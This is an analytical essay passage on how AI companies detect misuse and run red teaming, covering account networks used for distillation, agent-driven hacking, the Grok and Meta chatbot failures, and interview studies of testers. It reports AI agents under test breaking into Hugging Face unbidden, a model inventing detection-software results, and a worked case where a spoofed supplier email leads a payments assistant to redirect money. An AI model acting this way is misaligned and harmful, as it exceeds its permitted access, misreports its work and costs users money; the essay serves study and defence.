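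A fraud investigator who finds thousands of linked accounts asking for programming help might wrongly conclude that they belong to a reseller of cheap access, as some such networks do. Someone who trains models is more likely to notice that the answers would make good training data. Machine-learning researchers can also make the answers less useful for training, while fraud specialists can make accounts harder to get. An AI company that relied on only one of these defenses would address only half of the problem.

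Raising the price of an account would not be enough to stop this kind of customer. Replacing 3,500 accounts at $20 each, the price that ruined the small-time offender in the earlier example, would cost $70,000, which a company the size of Alibaba could easily afford. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. The accounts were linked through the service that supplied them, so investigators still had to work out which customer had sent which request.

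The copying also harmed Moonshot's customers. Anthropic says that in ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Some requests contained live passwords or confidential code. A separate criminal group did the reverse, selling discounted access to "Claude" that was really another model and stealing the buyers' login details. Fraud investigators know this kind of substitution well, but a researcher who thought of distillation only as model theft might not ask whose conversations the thieves were collecting.

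### Hacking and biology

Fraud experience would have helped little in many of the other cases. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents kept working unattended. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and it takes a security expert to tell which are real.

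In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A lone activist targeted 42 organizations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

These cases go further than those OpenAI reported in October 2025, when it found no sign that its models had given hackers new abilities. The difference may reflect better models, but the two companies also had different users, and each chose which cases to publish. Even in 2026, Anthropic says none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. AI reduced the labor involved, but people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole.

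This partly supports the view that new technology leaves most of an old crime unchanged, but it also supports the warning that experience can mislead. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded government, and Anthropic says they can no longer rely on this. An expert who knew every step of the activist's attack could still have wrongly guessed that a large team was behind it.

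The biological cases show why companies need several kinds of specialist. In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research could have helped with vaccines or made the virus more dangerous, and only someone who understood virology could see both possibilities. Investigators noticed that civilian scientists planned to do the work at a military institute. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

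In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The filter let most of this through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. One researcher wanted the identities of a toxin and a viral protein kept vague in progress reports to a national research program. This might point to a secret weapons program, or the scientists might just have been protecting their work. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. It concluded that filters are not a reliable way to determine intent in this kind of research and that the most capable biological tools should go only to users it has verified.

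Another weapons case would be more familiar to financial investigators. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and request quotes for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such purchases are hard to detect because each request looks mundane. Without needing to know how a missile works, someone who has investigated sanctions violations would look at who was buying and where the goods were going.

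### What the reports leave out

Anthropic says the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report is therefore useful for finding unfamiliar misuse pathways but not for estimating how common they are. It describes nine influence operations and one network of fake dating apps, but these counts don't show how common propaganda is relative to fraud.

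No report gives both the number of accounts investigators examined and the number that turned out to be abusive. Anthropic came closest when it searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it doesn't say how many accounts it searched or how many suspicious projects it might have missed.

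The reports also don't count honest users who lost their accounts, although even a good detector can flag more honest users than fraudsters when fraud is rare. OpenAI acknowledges that much suspicious activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive. It says it therefore looks at patterns of behavior, but it doesn't say how often those patterns lead it to suspect the wrong person.

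Investigators tend to find what they know how to look for. After a case, Anthropic often builds detectors based on the operator's behavior, which makes similar operations easier to find. A rise in reports of fake news networks could therefore mean that the networks are spreading or that the detectors have improved. An unfamiliar scheme may go unnoticed until someone outside the company complains. OpenAI calls AI investigations "an evolving discipline".

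Commercial interests may affect which cases a company publishes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts that probably originated in China and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold this view, so investigators could not have identified the campaign from the comments alone. OpenAI needs those data centers, so it had an additional reason to publicize the case. This doesn't make the findings wrong. OpenAI also reports on campaigns in which it has less at stake. In October, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian operations that used fake journalists and a fake think tank.

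Reporters can provide a partial check on AI companies' findings. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and the television program Frontline found that American technology plays a key role in industrial-scale fraud. The reporters said the extent of this role had not been clear before, even though AI companies had been publishing their own findings for more than two years.

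Companies could use outside tips to estimate how much misuse they miss, using the same reasoning as for the overlap between two red teams' lists. If a year's sound tips cover 50 operations and a company had already flagged 20 of them, it probably catches about 40 percent of the misuse that outsiders notice. The figure might be quite different for operations without visible victims, such as model copying, but this estimate would be more informative than another list of successful bans.

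Even complete figures would not show whether abuse specialists foresee more than machine-learning researchers do. Anthropic and OpenAI describe what their investigators found after release, with far more information than anyone had beforehand, but not what their staff had predicted. OpenAI has published a rough comparison of predicted and actual misuse only for GPT-3, whose early misuse differed from what the company had expected.

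## Product failures and whether missing expertise caused them

When people abuse a new AI product within days of its release, sometimes nobody at the company understood abuse, as critics tend to conclude. In other cases, somebody understood it well and the company released the product anyway, so hiring another specialist would have changed little.

To tell these apart, we can ask whether specialists already knew about this kind of abuse, whether anyone raised it before release, and whether a commercial choice explains the outcome better than ignorance does. A newly hired specialist prevents a failure only if she foresees it, nobody else would have pointed it out, and the company listens. If these chances are 90, 80 and 70 percent, she prevents about half of such failures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50). At a company where colleagues have almost certainly given the same warning and managers have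 made up their minds, the figures might be 95, 5 and 10 percent. Although slightly better at foreseeing failures, she would then prevent only about one in 200.

Almost any abuse looks familiar once it has happened, so judging whether missing expertise caused a failure requires evidence from before the release. Well-known failures also can't show how often expertise works, because journalists usually have nothing to report when a fraud investigator talks a company out of a dangerous feature.

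### GPT-3 and medical spam

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a text model that came before ChatGPT, in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company expected with what it found. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection mainly for misleading political content and, for the programming model Codex, malware. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

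Medical spam is one of the most familiar kinds of abuse. Internet companies were fighting spam before most of them had a trust-and-safety team, and someone who had run an email provider's filters would probably have put it near the top of a list of threats. The racist role-play is a less obvious case. Moderators know racist material well, but they usually remove it because other people can see it, and a user who acts out a fantasy alone with a model has no audience.

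OpenAI says it didn't anticipate some of the misuse and underestimated how common other misuse would be. It doesn't say which applies to spam. If nobody had thought of spam, a checklist might have been enough. If somebody had listed it but assumed it would be rare, OpenAI needed a person who knew how often it happens. The researchers who analyzed the August smart lock also seem to have lacked such a person.

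OpenAI had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018. It focused particularly on influence operations and worked with outside experts on them. A company that consults propaganda experts is likely to prepare well for propaganda, just as one that hires only payments investigators will produce threat models about payments.

Knowledge of past influence operations also led OpenAI to adopt a safeguard that did little good. People had written long misleading articles by hand in those operations, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could generate at a time. It later let some customers generate longer text in a pilot study and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Its staff came to believe that short posts, which draw attention to misleading material or make it look popular, might be the greater risk.

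The 300-word limit was a reasonable idea, since a propagandist could otherwise use the model to produce articles cheaply. But an ad for a miracle pill needs perhaps 40 words, and role-play proceeds a few lines at a time. Even a propagandist who wanted a 1,200-word article could get it in four requests. Someone who had written out the steps of a spam campaign might have noticed that none of them required a long text.

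There is little sign that OpenAI overlooked spam for commercial reasons. It kept a waiting list until 2021 or later, reviewed customers' proposed uses and limited how fast they could use the model, which probably lost it business. It does say that it first regarded GPT-3 as a research artifact rather than a product, and therefore filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Writing such policies is ordinary trust-and-safety work, so GPT-3 is fairly good evidence that missing expertise can matter.

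### Cloned voices at ElevenLabs

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs was similarly surprised in January 2023. Its software could copy a person's voice from a clean recording of a little over a minute, and anyone could sign up quickly. According to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023), the misuse began days after the company released a demo.

On Sunday, January 29, users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted clips of voices that sounded like celebrities. Vice found one in which an imitation of the actor Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*, and another in which an imitation of the commentator Ben Shapiro made racist remarks about a congresswoman. One post with many such clips included a link to ElevenLabs' service.

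The company responded on Monday by tweeting about a "crazy weekend" and asking Twitter users for "thoughts and feedback", Gizmodo Australia (2023) reported. It suggested it might require payment details or full identification, or check every cloning request by hand. By Wednesday it had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

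Specialists had seen both parts of this before. Vice compared the clips to deepfake video, which people first used to make pornography of specific people without their consent. Forum users had long seized on free new tools to cause offense. Anyone who had spent a year on account abuse could have listed the fixes ElevenLabs proposed, which were payment checks, identity checks and manual review, before the launch.

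We don't know whether anyone at ElevenLabs had warned about the danger. The company said it could trace any clip to the user who generated it, so it had at least kept the records an investigator would need. Its founders were a former Google machine-learning engineer and a former deployment strategist at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and they had just announced $2 million in funding. A company that small may not have had anyone whose job was to think about abuse, though we can't tell that from the founders' résumés.

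Free, easy sign-up helps a startup become known, so ElevenLabs also had a commercial reason to launch as it did. But within three days it announced that it would end free voice cloning. If it had knowingly accepted the abuse in exchange for growth, it would probably have waited longer, unless it had underestimated the bad publicity. Ignorance seems the more likely explanation, although the evidence is much weaker than for GPT-3.

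The new rules were better suited to deterring that weekend's offenders than later ones. A small charge puts off many people who want to make an offensive joke, but it hardly matters to someone with a political purpose. A year later, someone used a fake recording of Joe Biden to urge people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. ElevenLabs banned an account over it, according to *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024).

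### Grok's images of real people

Ignorance is a much less convincing explanation for what happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can publicly ask Grok's account there to edit a photo, and in late December 2025 large numbers of them began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualized images of men, women and children. According to The Decoder, 101 images in the sample appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 overall. The group used AI to help sort the images, and that figure is sensitive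 to small errors. If one in every thousand of the other images had been wrongly counted as showing children, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes.

Months earlier, in August 2025, civil society and child safety groups had warned in a letter that xAI was one small step from unleashing a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, who said the image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". The later dates in this timeline come from The Decoder, Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), DW and Futurism.

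| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Outside groups warn xAI about its image generator |
| December 31 | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| January 3, 2026 | X's safety team blames users and says they may lose their accounts |
| January 8 | X first restricts the feature |
| January 14 | X says Grok's account can no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
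| January 15 | Grok's separate app and website are still making nude images of real people |

Other companies had prepared for such requests. When Reuters repeated its tests of Grok with 43 prompts, 29 still produced sexualized images. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Whether researchers or abuse specialists were responsible for those safeguards, xAI could have copied the idea of refusing such requests without any special insight into offenders.

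Some people inside Musk's companies reportedly saw the danger too. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* describes a waiver in which xAI asked the employees who shaped Grok's answers to agree to work with sexual and other disturbing material. According to ForkLog's summary of the Post's findings, X's safety team told managers more than once that people could use the AI tools to make sexual pictures of celebrities or children. Musk wanted Grok to be more popular and introduced a new measure of success, "user activity seconds". xAI chose to develop sexual content and AI companions.

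The Post relied on documents and about half a dozen former employees, according to heise online's *Media report*. The newspaper obtained a copy of the waiver, and two of the former employees confirmed receiving it, so the account does not rest only on the word of people who may have grievances. Data workers also described finding explicit material involving minors, which Grok had occasionally generated. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* reports that xAI told them to flag and isolate it so that it would not influence later training. The company therefore knew that its model could produce such material.

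ForkLog also reports that xAI had only two or three people responsible for preventing serious harm. A company decides how many such people to employ. If it keeps the team small because safety work would slow the product down, any lack of expertise is a result of that commercial choice, not a separate explanation for the failure.

A specialist might still have pointed out where the altered pictures would appear, which Johnston's warning about the image generator did not cover. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95 percent of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts. An altered picture could therefore appear directly under a woman's own photograph, where her friends and followers would see it. Someone who had handled harassment cases would probably have asked about this, whereas a tester who looked only at Grok's output would have judged the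 picture itself. But a model that refused to make the picture would have prevented the harm from both the picture and its placement.

X's first response shows that experience from social media can also mislead. Treating users as the offenders and suspending their accounts is a normal approach when users upload the material themselves. Here the company's own product was generating the material, so X could have stopped most of the abuse by changing the product instead of acting against individual users.

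### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's chatbots are the strongest counterexample to the idea that companies fail because they lack expertise. Meta employed child-safety specialists, and they objected in writing.

In 2023, contestants at the hacker conference Defcon tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much less likely to do so than its rivals', but it was also more boring, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). People familiar with the episode told the newspaper that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. The chatbot's good result in this red-teaming contest thus helped persuade Meta to loosen its rules, including by exempting romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

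Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on emails that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create underage romantic companions was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. In another email, Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers, and predicted a backlash. Few people outside engineering could have been better placed than these three to influence the decision.

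In March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. In October 2025, 19 months later, Meta announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026, Meta temporarily suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether while it built a new version.

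Meta says the attorney general selected documents to create a misleading picture. None of the documents cited in the filing is a message from Zuckerberg, but a February 2024 message records his view that Meta should block explicit conversations for at least its younger teenage users. The same message says that adults should not have romances with underage characters. However, according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". The documents support the claim that Meta overruled its specialists on some safeguards, but not that Zuckerberg wanted everything its chatbots did.

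Testing had also found the problem. An employee wrote that red teamers had needed only a few prompts to get inappropriate material from the chatbot, even after telling it that they were 13. The Journal later got similar results in hundreds of test conversations. A Meta spokesman said the use it described was so manufactured that it was "hypothetical", but the company still changed the product.

The Journal published its article in April 2025. Within days, senators wrote to Zuckerberg, citing "repeated warnings and apparent internal concerns" (U.S. Senate, 2025), and state attorneys general followed with a letter in May (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Meta's internal rules still allowed romantic conversations with children that August, when Reuters asked about them.

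Those rules ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them, according to the Reuters investigation carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Under the rules, a chatbot could engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and praise the body of an eight-year-old, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were erroneous and removed them. Hawley (2025), a US senator, complained that Meta removed them only after the public found out.

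The guidance was probably deliberate, because somebody had written a sample answer, explained why it was acceptable and decided where the limit should be. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, said Meta was using the document to train its model. He was also confident that Meta would not have allowed a human user to write such things to a child. The company's moderators would therefore have known the right answer.

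It is unclear why the reviewers approved the passages. They may not have read every example in such a long document, or they may have thought executives had already settled the question. The reported list of approvers doesn't mention child-safety staff, so people with relevant experience may not have seen the final text, although Horwitz reported that safety staff helped write the guidelines. Adding a specialist to the review would have helped in some of these cases, but probably not if the reviewers believed the decision wasn't theirs to make.

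Pressure from senior colleagues, rather than any clearer sign of danger, apparently changed Zuckerberg's mind about one safeguard. The Journal reports that he initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. After staff lobbied for months and enlisted more senior executives in late 2024, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from chatbots that other users had created. Meta denies that he resisted adding safeguards. Red teamers also describe this kind of organizational resistance.

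In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ruled on the state's claim that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), the judge observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. The judge found this misuse foreseeable and ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualized chats with users under 18 in the state. Meta said it would appeal, according to DW.

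The chatbots take up only a few paragraphs of a long judgment about social media. A judge can also find something foreseeable without deciding whether anyone foresaw it, so the emails are better evidence of what Meta's staff knew. The ruling is more useful for the judge's observation that Meta had years of experience with teenagers who ignore instructions. Meta could have applied that experience to chatbots without hiring anyone.

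The source of the evidence may affect which explanation looks right. OpenAI told the GPT-3 story itself, and most companies would rather admit that they failed to foresee a problem than that they knew about it and went ahead. Much of the evidence about Grok and Meta comes from former employees and a state that was suing, all of whom have reason to emphasize the warnings managers ignored. Nobody has published ElevenLabs' internal emails from before its launch, which could make its failure look either more or less like Meta's.

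### A test that the experts passed

In other cases, a company consults specialists, listens to them and still misses the problem. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, describes such a case in *GenAI, Disinformation & The Critical Importance Of Applied Real World LLM Red Teaming*. Its staff were testing a leading AI model that can interpret pictures. When they asked whether an image was a deepfake, the model labeled real photographs of some politicians as fake and deepfakes of others as authentic. It also invented results from detection software it had never run.

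GDELT reported this to the company, which treated it as urgent. The company was surprised because academics, consultants and trust-and-safety specialists had already tested the model on election deepfakes and concluded that this could not happen. GDELT says its own basic tests exposed the problem in less than a minute. When GDELT staff and the company went through the experts' prompts, they found that nobody had asked the model whether images of different politicians were fake.

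This is only GDELT's account, and it gives no date and names neither the company nor the experts, who might tell the story differently. GDELT also has an interest in its conclusion that AI companies should rely more on outsiders who, like GDELT, use the models for real work. It says the errors were systematic but doesn't say how many images it tried. With only two real photographs and two deepfakes, a model guessing at random would get all four wrong one time in 16. With ten of each, the chance of getting them all wrong would be about one in a million.

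If the account is roughly right, the experts may have missed the problem because they were thinking about offenders. Someone who has investigated election interference will naturally ask whether a model will help make or spread a deepfake. The person at risk in this case was an honest voter who had seen a picture online and wanted to know if it was real. Weidinger and colleagues found a similar gap between what red teamers test and what ordinary users complain about.

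An offender could exploit the same flaw. A politician's supporters could ask the model about an embarrassing but genuine photograph and publish its answer as proof that the picture was fake. They would not need to trick the model or ask for anything forbidden.

GDELT blames "groupthink" among trust-and-safety experts, but one unnamed case can't show how common that is. People who use a model heavily for news analysis would have blind spots too. A simpler remedy would be to give every team of experts a few hundred questions that ordinary people ask about the subject, to test before anything clever. The company should also be wary of the word "never" in an expert's report. By its own standards, it had done what critics of AI companies recommend, and the experts' approval may have made it less likely to keep looking for problems.

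In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human abuser directing them. An investigator who starts with an offender's motives and income has little to work with in such a case. Someone who studies how models behave during training and testing is more likely to anticipate it.

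## Interviews with people who do red teaming

Meta's red teamers found the problem with its chatbot easily but had a harder time getting the company to act on it. Researchers have interviewed red teamers elsewhere about who decides what they test and what happens to the results, and some interviewees describe similar trouble.

### Three sets of interviews

For their paper *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. The interviewees were company testers, contractors, engineers, university researchers and one outside expert in risk and crisis management. More than half had done red teaming for less than a year. Some of the paper's counts are out of 15, probably because they leave out two pilot interviews.

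*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. The researchers found the interviewees mainly through two websites where people publish datasets and code. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

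*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews, nearly all from the last five months of 2023, and on observations of three public events, including the 2023 red-teaming contest at Defcon. Its participants ranged from security staff at technology companies to contracted testers and community college students.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a company loses a finding, because the person who reported it can explain what happened next. They can't show how often this happens, because people with a complaint may be more willing to talk, and the researchers heard more from testers than from the managers who turned them down. They also can't show whether fraud investigators find more problems than machine-learning researchers do, because none of the three samples appears to include a fraud investigator and nobody counted the problems each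 participant had found.

### Whose idea of harm

None of the 22 dataset builders reported working with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although some thought it would help. One told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. The recruitment method partly explains this result, since a fraud investigator is unlikely to have published a dataset. The result still matters because many later papers take their definitions of harm from datasets like these.

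Those definitions can be personal. One participant mostly chose requests for help with illegal activities, because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another participant's team studied stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with the labels.

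Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts. They judged their work by the attack success rate and by how much of that space they had covered. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, in which the model answers one message. Such tests would not expose a scheme like the rental scam.

A company may invite an expert and still not use what the expert knows. The crisis specialist in Ren and colleagues' sample helped test a chatbot that a government body was developing. His team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different set of keywords, and they discussed only the keywords on the list. A fraud investigator in either job would have had little chance to raise fraud risks.

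A risk-management expert complained to Singh and colleagues that companies were recruiting people with no skill in testing and treating their results as valid. Even experts can misjudge how a chatbot will change their own field. Psychologists advised one company on training its therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or annoyed when the chatbot sent them standard psychological questionnaires. The team shortened the questionnaires after seeing how impatient people became.

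### How OpenAI chooses outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more deliberate method, in which staff begin with threat modeling. They consider what the new model may be able to do, how people are likely to use it and where earlier models caused trouble. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a question about who might harm whom, and how. OpenAI then looks for testers with suitable professional backgrounds, languages and locations. It prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behavior for GPT-4, and misleading and biased pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3.

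According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), internal teams set the first priorities, and outsiders later refine or expand them. This makes sense because employees know the new model best, but it also means OpenAI will probably invite a fraud investigator only if somebody there has already thought of fraud. The company consulted propaganda experts before it released GPT-3 and was then surprised by medical spam. Asking a few outsiders for ideas before choosing the areas to test would reduce the risk of missing a threat and cost very little.

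OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions to testers exploring new risks, which leaves some room for unexpected findings. Red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature revealed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether it took an expert to notice this.

It is also unclear how many of OpenAI's outside testers have been abuse specialists. In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) say that the more than 50 experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity. This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's emphasis on natural sciences. Neither account breaks down the findings by profession.

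What a specialist can test depends on which version of the system she gets. OpenAI's paper compares several kinds of access, with consequences for anyone studying fraud:

| Version | What a tester can learn | What a fraud investigator would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do | Whether any safeguard works |
| Before release, with safeguards | Whether refusals and filters work | Possibly the account checks and the staff response to abuse |
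| After release | How the whole system works, including enforcement | The chance to prevent harm to the first customers |

The safeguards that matter most against the rental scam may therefore be missing from the version she tests before release.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose an AI company is about to release an assistant that can read a customer's email and pay bills. The company hires a retired bank fraud investigator to test it. She sets up a test account for a joinery firm, then emails the firm from its timber supplier's usual address to say the supplier has changed banks. The assistant updates the supplier's account number and, when the next invoice arrives, pays the new account without asking anyone.

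The company could have missed this finding if it had asked her to look only for offensive or illegal answers. OpenAI's published list of testing areas would have given her room to look for it, because the list includes the question of whether tools for purchases and financial transactions create new risks. But even a broad list can narrow people's thinking. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers with a list of known harms tend to fall back on it, even when their instructions encourage them to look further.

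The test might also have missed the problem. If the assistant couldn't make payments in the test version, she could only have asked it what it would do. If she had tested single messages, she would have seen only a polite acknowledgment of the bank change, because the loss comes days later with the invoice.

She then has to report what happened. OpenAI asks testers to record the prompts and answers, the kind of harm, a risk rating and sometimes the reasons for the rating. The reasons matter here because the conversation looks like ordinary office work. She would rate the risk high, since the joiner may never get the money back. An engineer who reads only the emails might rate it low, because the assistant did what a trusted supplier asked.

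OpenAI next checks whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, staff decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. This can take a long time. A practitioner whose company had enlisted him in red teaming said that colleagues push back against making policy from one example. Somebody has to find more cases, name the problem and measure it, and a company's choice to measure some problems first delays work on the others.

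A fix may have to come from a different team. One security practitioner said the solution is often to change the software around the model rather than the model itself. In this case, the payments team could hold the first payment to any new account until the joiner has phoned the supplier on a number he already had. A researcher who trained models said the people who know how to reduce a harm work far from the people with the power to do it.

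Eleven of Ren and colleagues' participants said that red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day his boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another tester's team was testing weather-forecasting software and managed to pause the sensors connected to it. The managers had liked the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw, and when the managers understood how serious it was, they angrily ordered the testers to stop.

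Most practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other checks, when the product and its uses are clear. Someone testing an early version can waste days on problems the developers were about to fix. But whether an email should be able to change where money goes is a design question, and the investigator could have raised it before the assistant was built. The company would do better to pay for two days of her time at that stage and eight days at the end.

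Finally, somebody has to check that the fix works. OpenAI turns some of its testers' prompts into automatic tests for later models. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a larger set, then checked automatically that the system refused or rewrote requests that broke its rules. For the joiner's assistant, a good retest would put the bank details in an attachment, or spread the messages over a week. It would also include suppliers who really had changed banks, to check that their bills still got paid.

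The investigator might never learn what came of her report. Singh and colleagues found that organizations rarely told consultants what they had done about the problems they reported. One academic knew that the developers might use his prompts to update a filter or the content policy, but not whether they had. If the investigator isn't told about a fix, the company loses the person most likely to notice that it stops only her exact email.

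To see how much these losses could matter, suppose a specialist can spot 20 serious problems, and each has an 80 percent chance of getting through each of five stages (scoping, testing, rating, fixing and retesting). About seven would end in a working fix (20 × 0.8⁵). A better specialist who can spot 30 would get about ten fixed. With the first specialist and a 95 percent chance at each stage, about 15 would be fixed. No study has measured the real chances, but a company that loses most of its findings may gain more by losing fewer of them than by hiring a better expert.

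### The consultant and the in-house investigator

An investigator on the company's staff would see real frauds every day and could tell within weeks whether the payment hold was working. She would also see when offenders started asking victims to confirm the new account by text message. None of the three studies describes an interview with someone in this position, so this comparison with consultants is an inference from what consultants lack.

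The difference affects what testers learn as well as what gets fixed. Clear feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, and a consultant who never hears what happened doesn't get it. An academic who had tested models for several companies said she learned more with each one. She was probably getting better at making models fail, but she would need to see what happened after release to learn which failures hurt people.

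An in-house investigator sees only the abuse that her company detects or hears about, and usually only after release. Working closely with the developers can also narrow her thinking. One of Ren and colleagues' participants said that testers who know how a model was trained look for flaws in the training and walk into the defenders' trap. Testers who know a system too well can also become complacent, though those who know nothing about it may not know where to start.

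Working inside the company doesn't bring authority, either. On one government project in China, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Meta's head of child safety policy was senior, but his written objections still didn't settle the matter. An investigator who can hold payments herself is in a much stronger position than one who has to ask the payments team.

A company could use both roles. The consultant would write down her ideas before seeing the company's own list, so that the staff don't steer her. The investigator would then take responsibility for each finding until somebody has retested the fix. He or she would also tell the consultant what happened, and could do this in a short phone call six months later.

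### Secrecy, pay and familiar faces

Companies usually make outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, which practitioners broadly accept as a condition of seeing unfinished models. But the agreements can lead testers to withhold the problems they were hired to find. Contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they often didn't report safety problems to the company, because they wanted to be free to speak or write about them later.

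Pay also affects who takes part. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies compensate some experts with prestige, job opportunities or credits for using their models instead of money. A professor with a salary can afford to accept and may get a paper out of it, but a retired investigator has less use for credits. At $150 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of her time would cost $12,000, less than a fraudster would make from two successful invoice frauds. One governance expert suggested that governments and foundations pay testers, so that testers don't depend on the companies whose models they criticize.

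Companies may keep inviting the same people, who have already signed the forms and know how to write a useful report. A researcher who works on online abuse of women said that people in her field often end up testing these systems. OpenAI acknowledges that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business, so they have a reason to want another invitation. Repeat testers may avoid awkward findings or reuse their earlier ideas on a new model.

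None of the interview studies tested whether repeat advisers come to think alike, as GDELT believes the election experts did. A company could check this by asking each adviser to list threats separately every year, and invite more newcomers if the regulars' lists increasingly overlap. It should still keep some regulars, because they know which old problems tend to come back.

### The strain on testers

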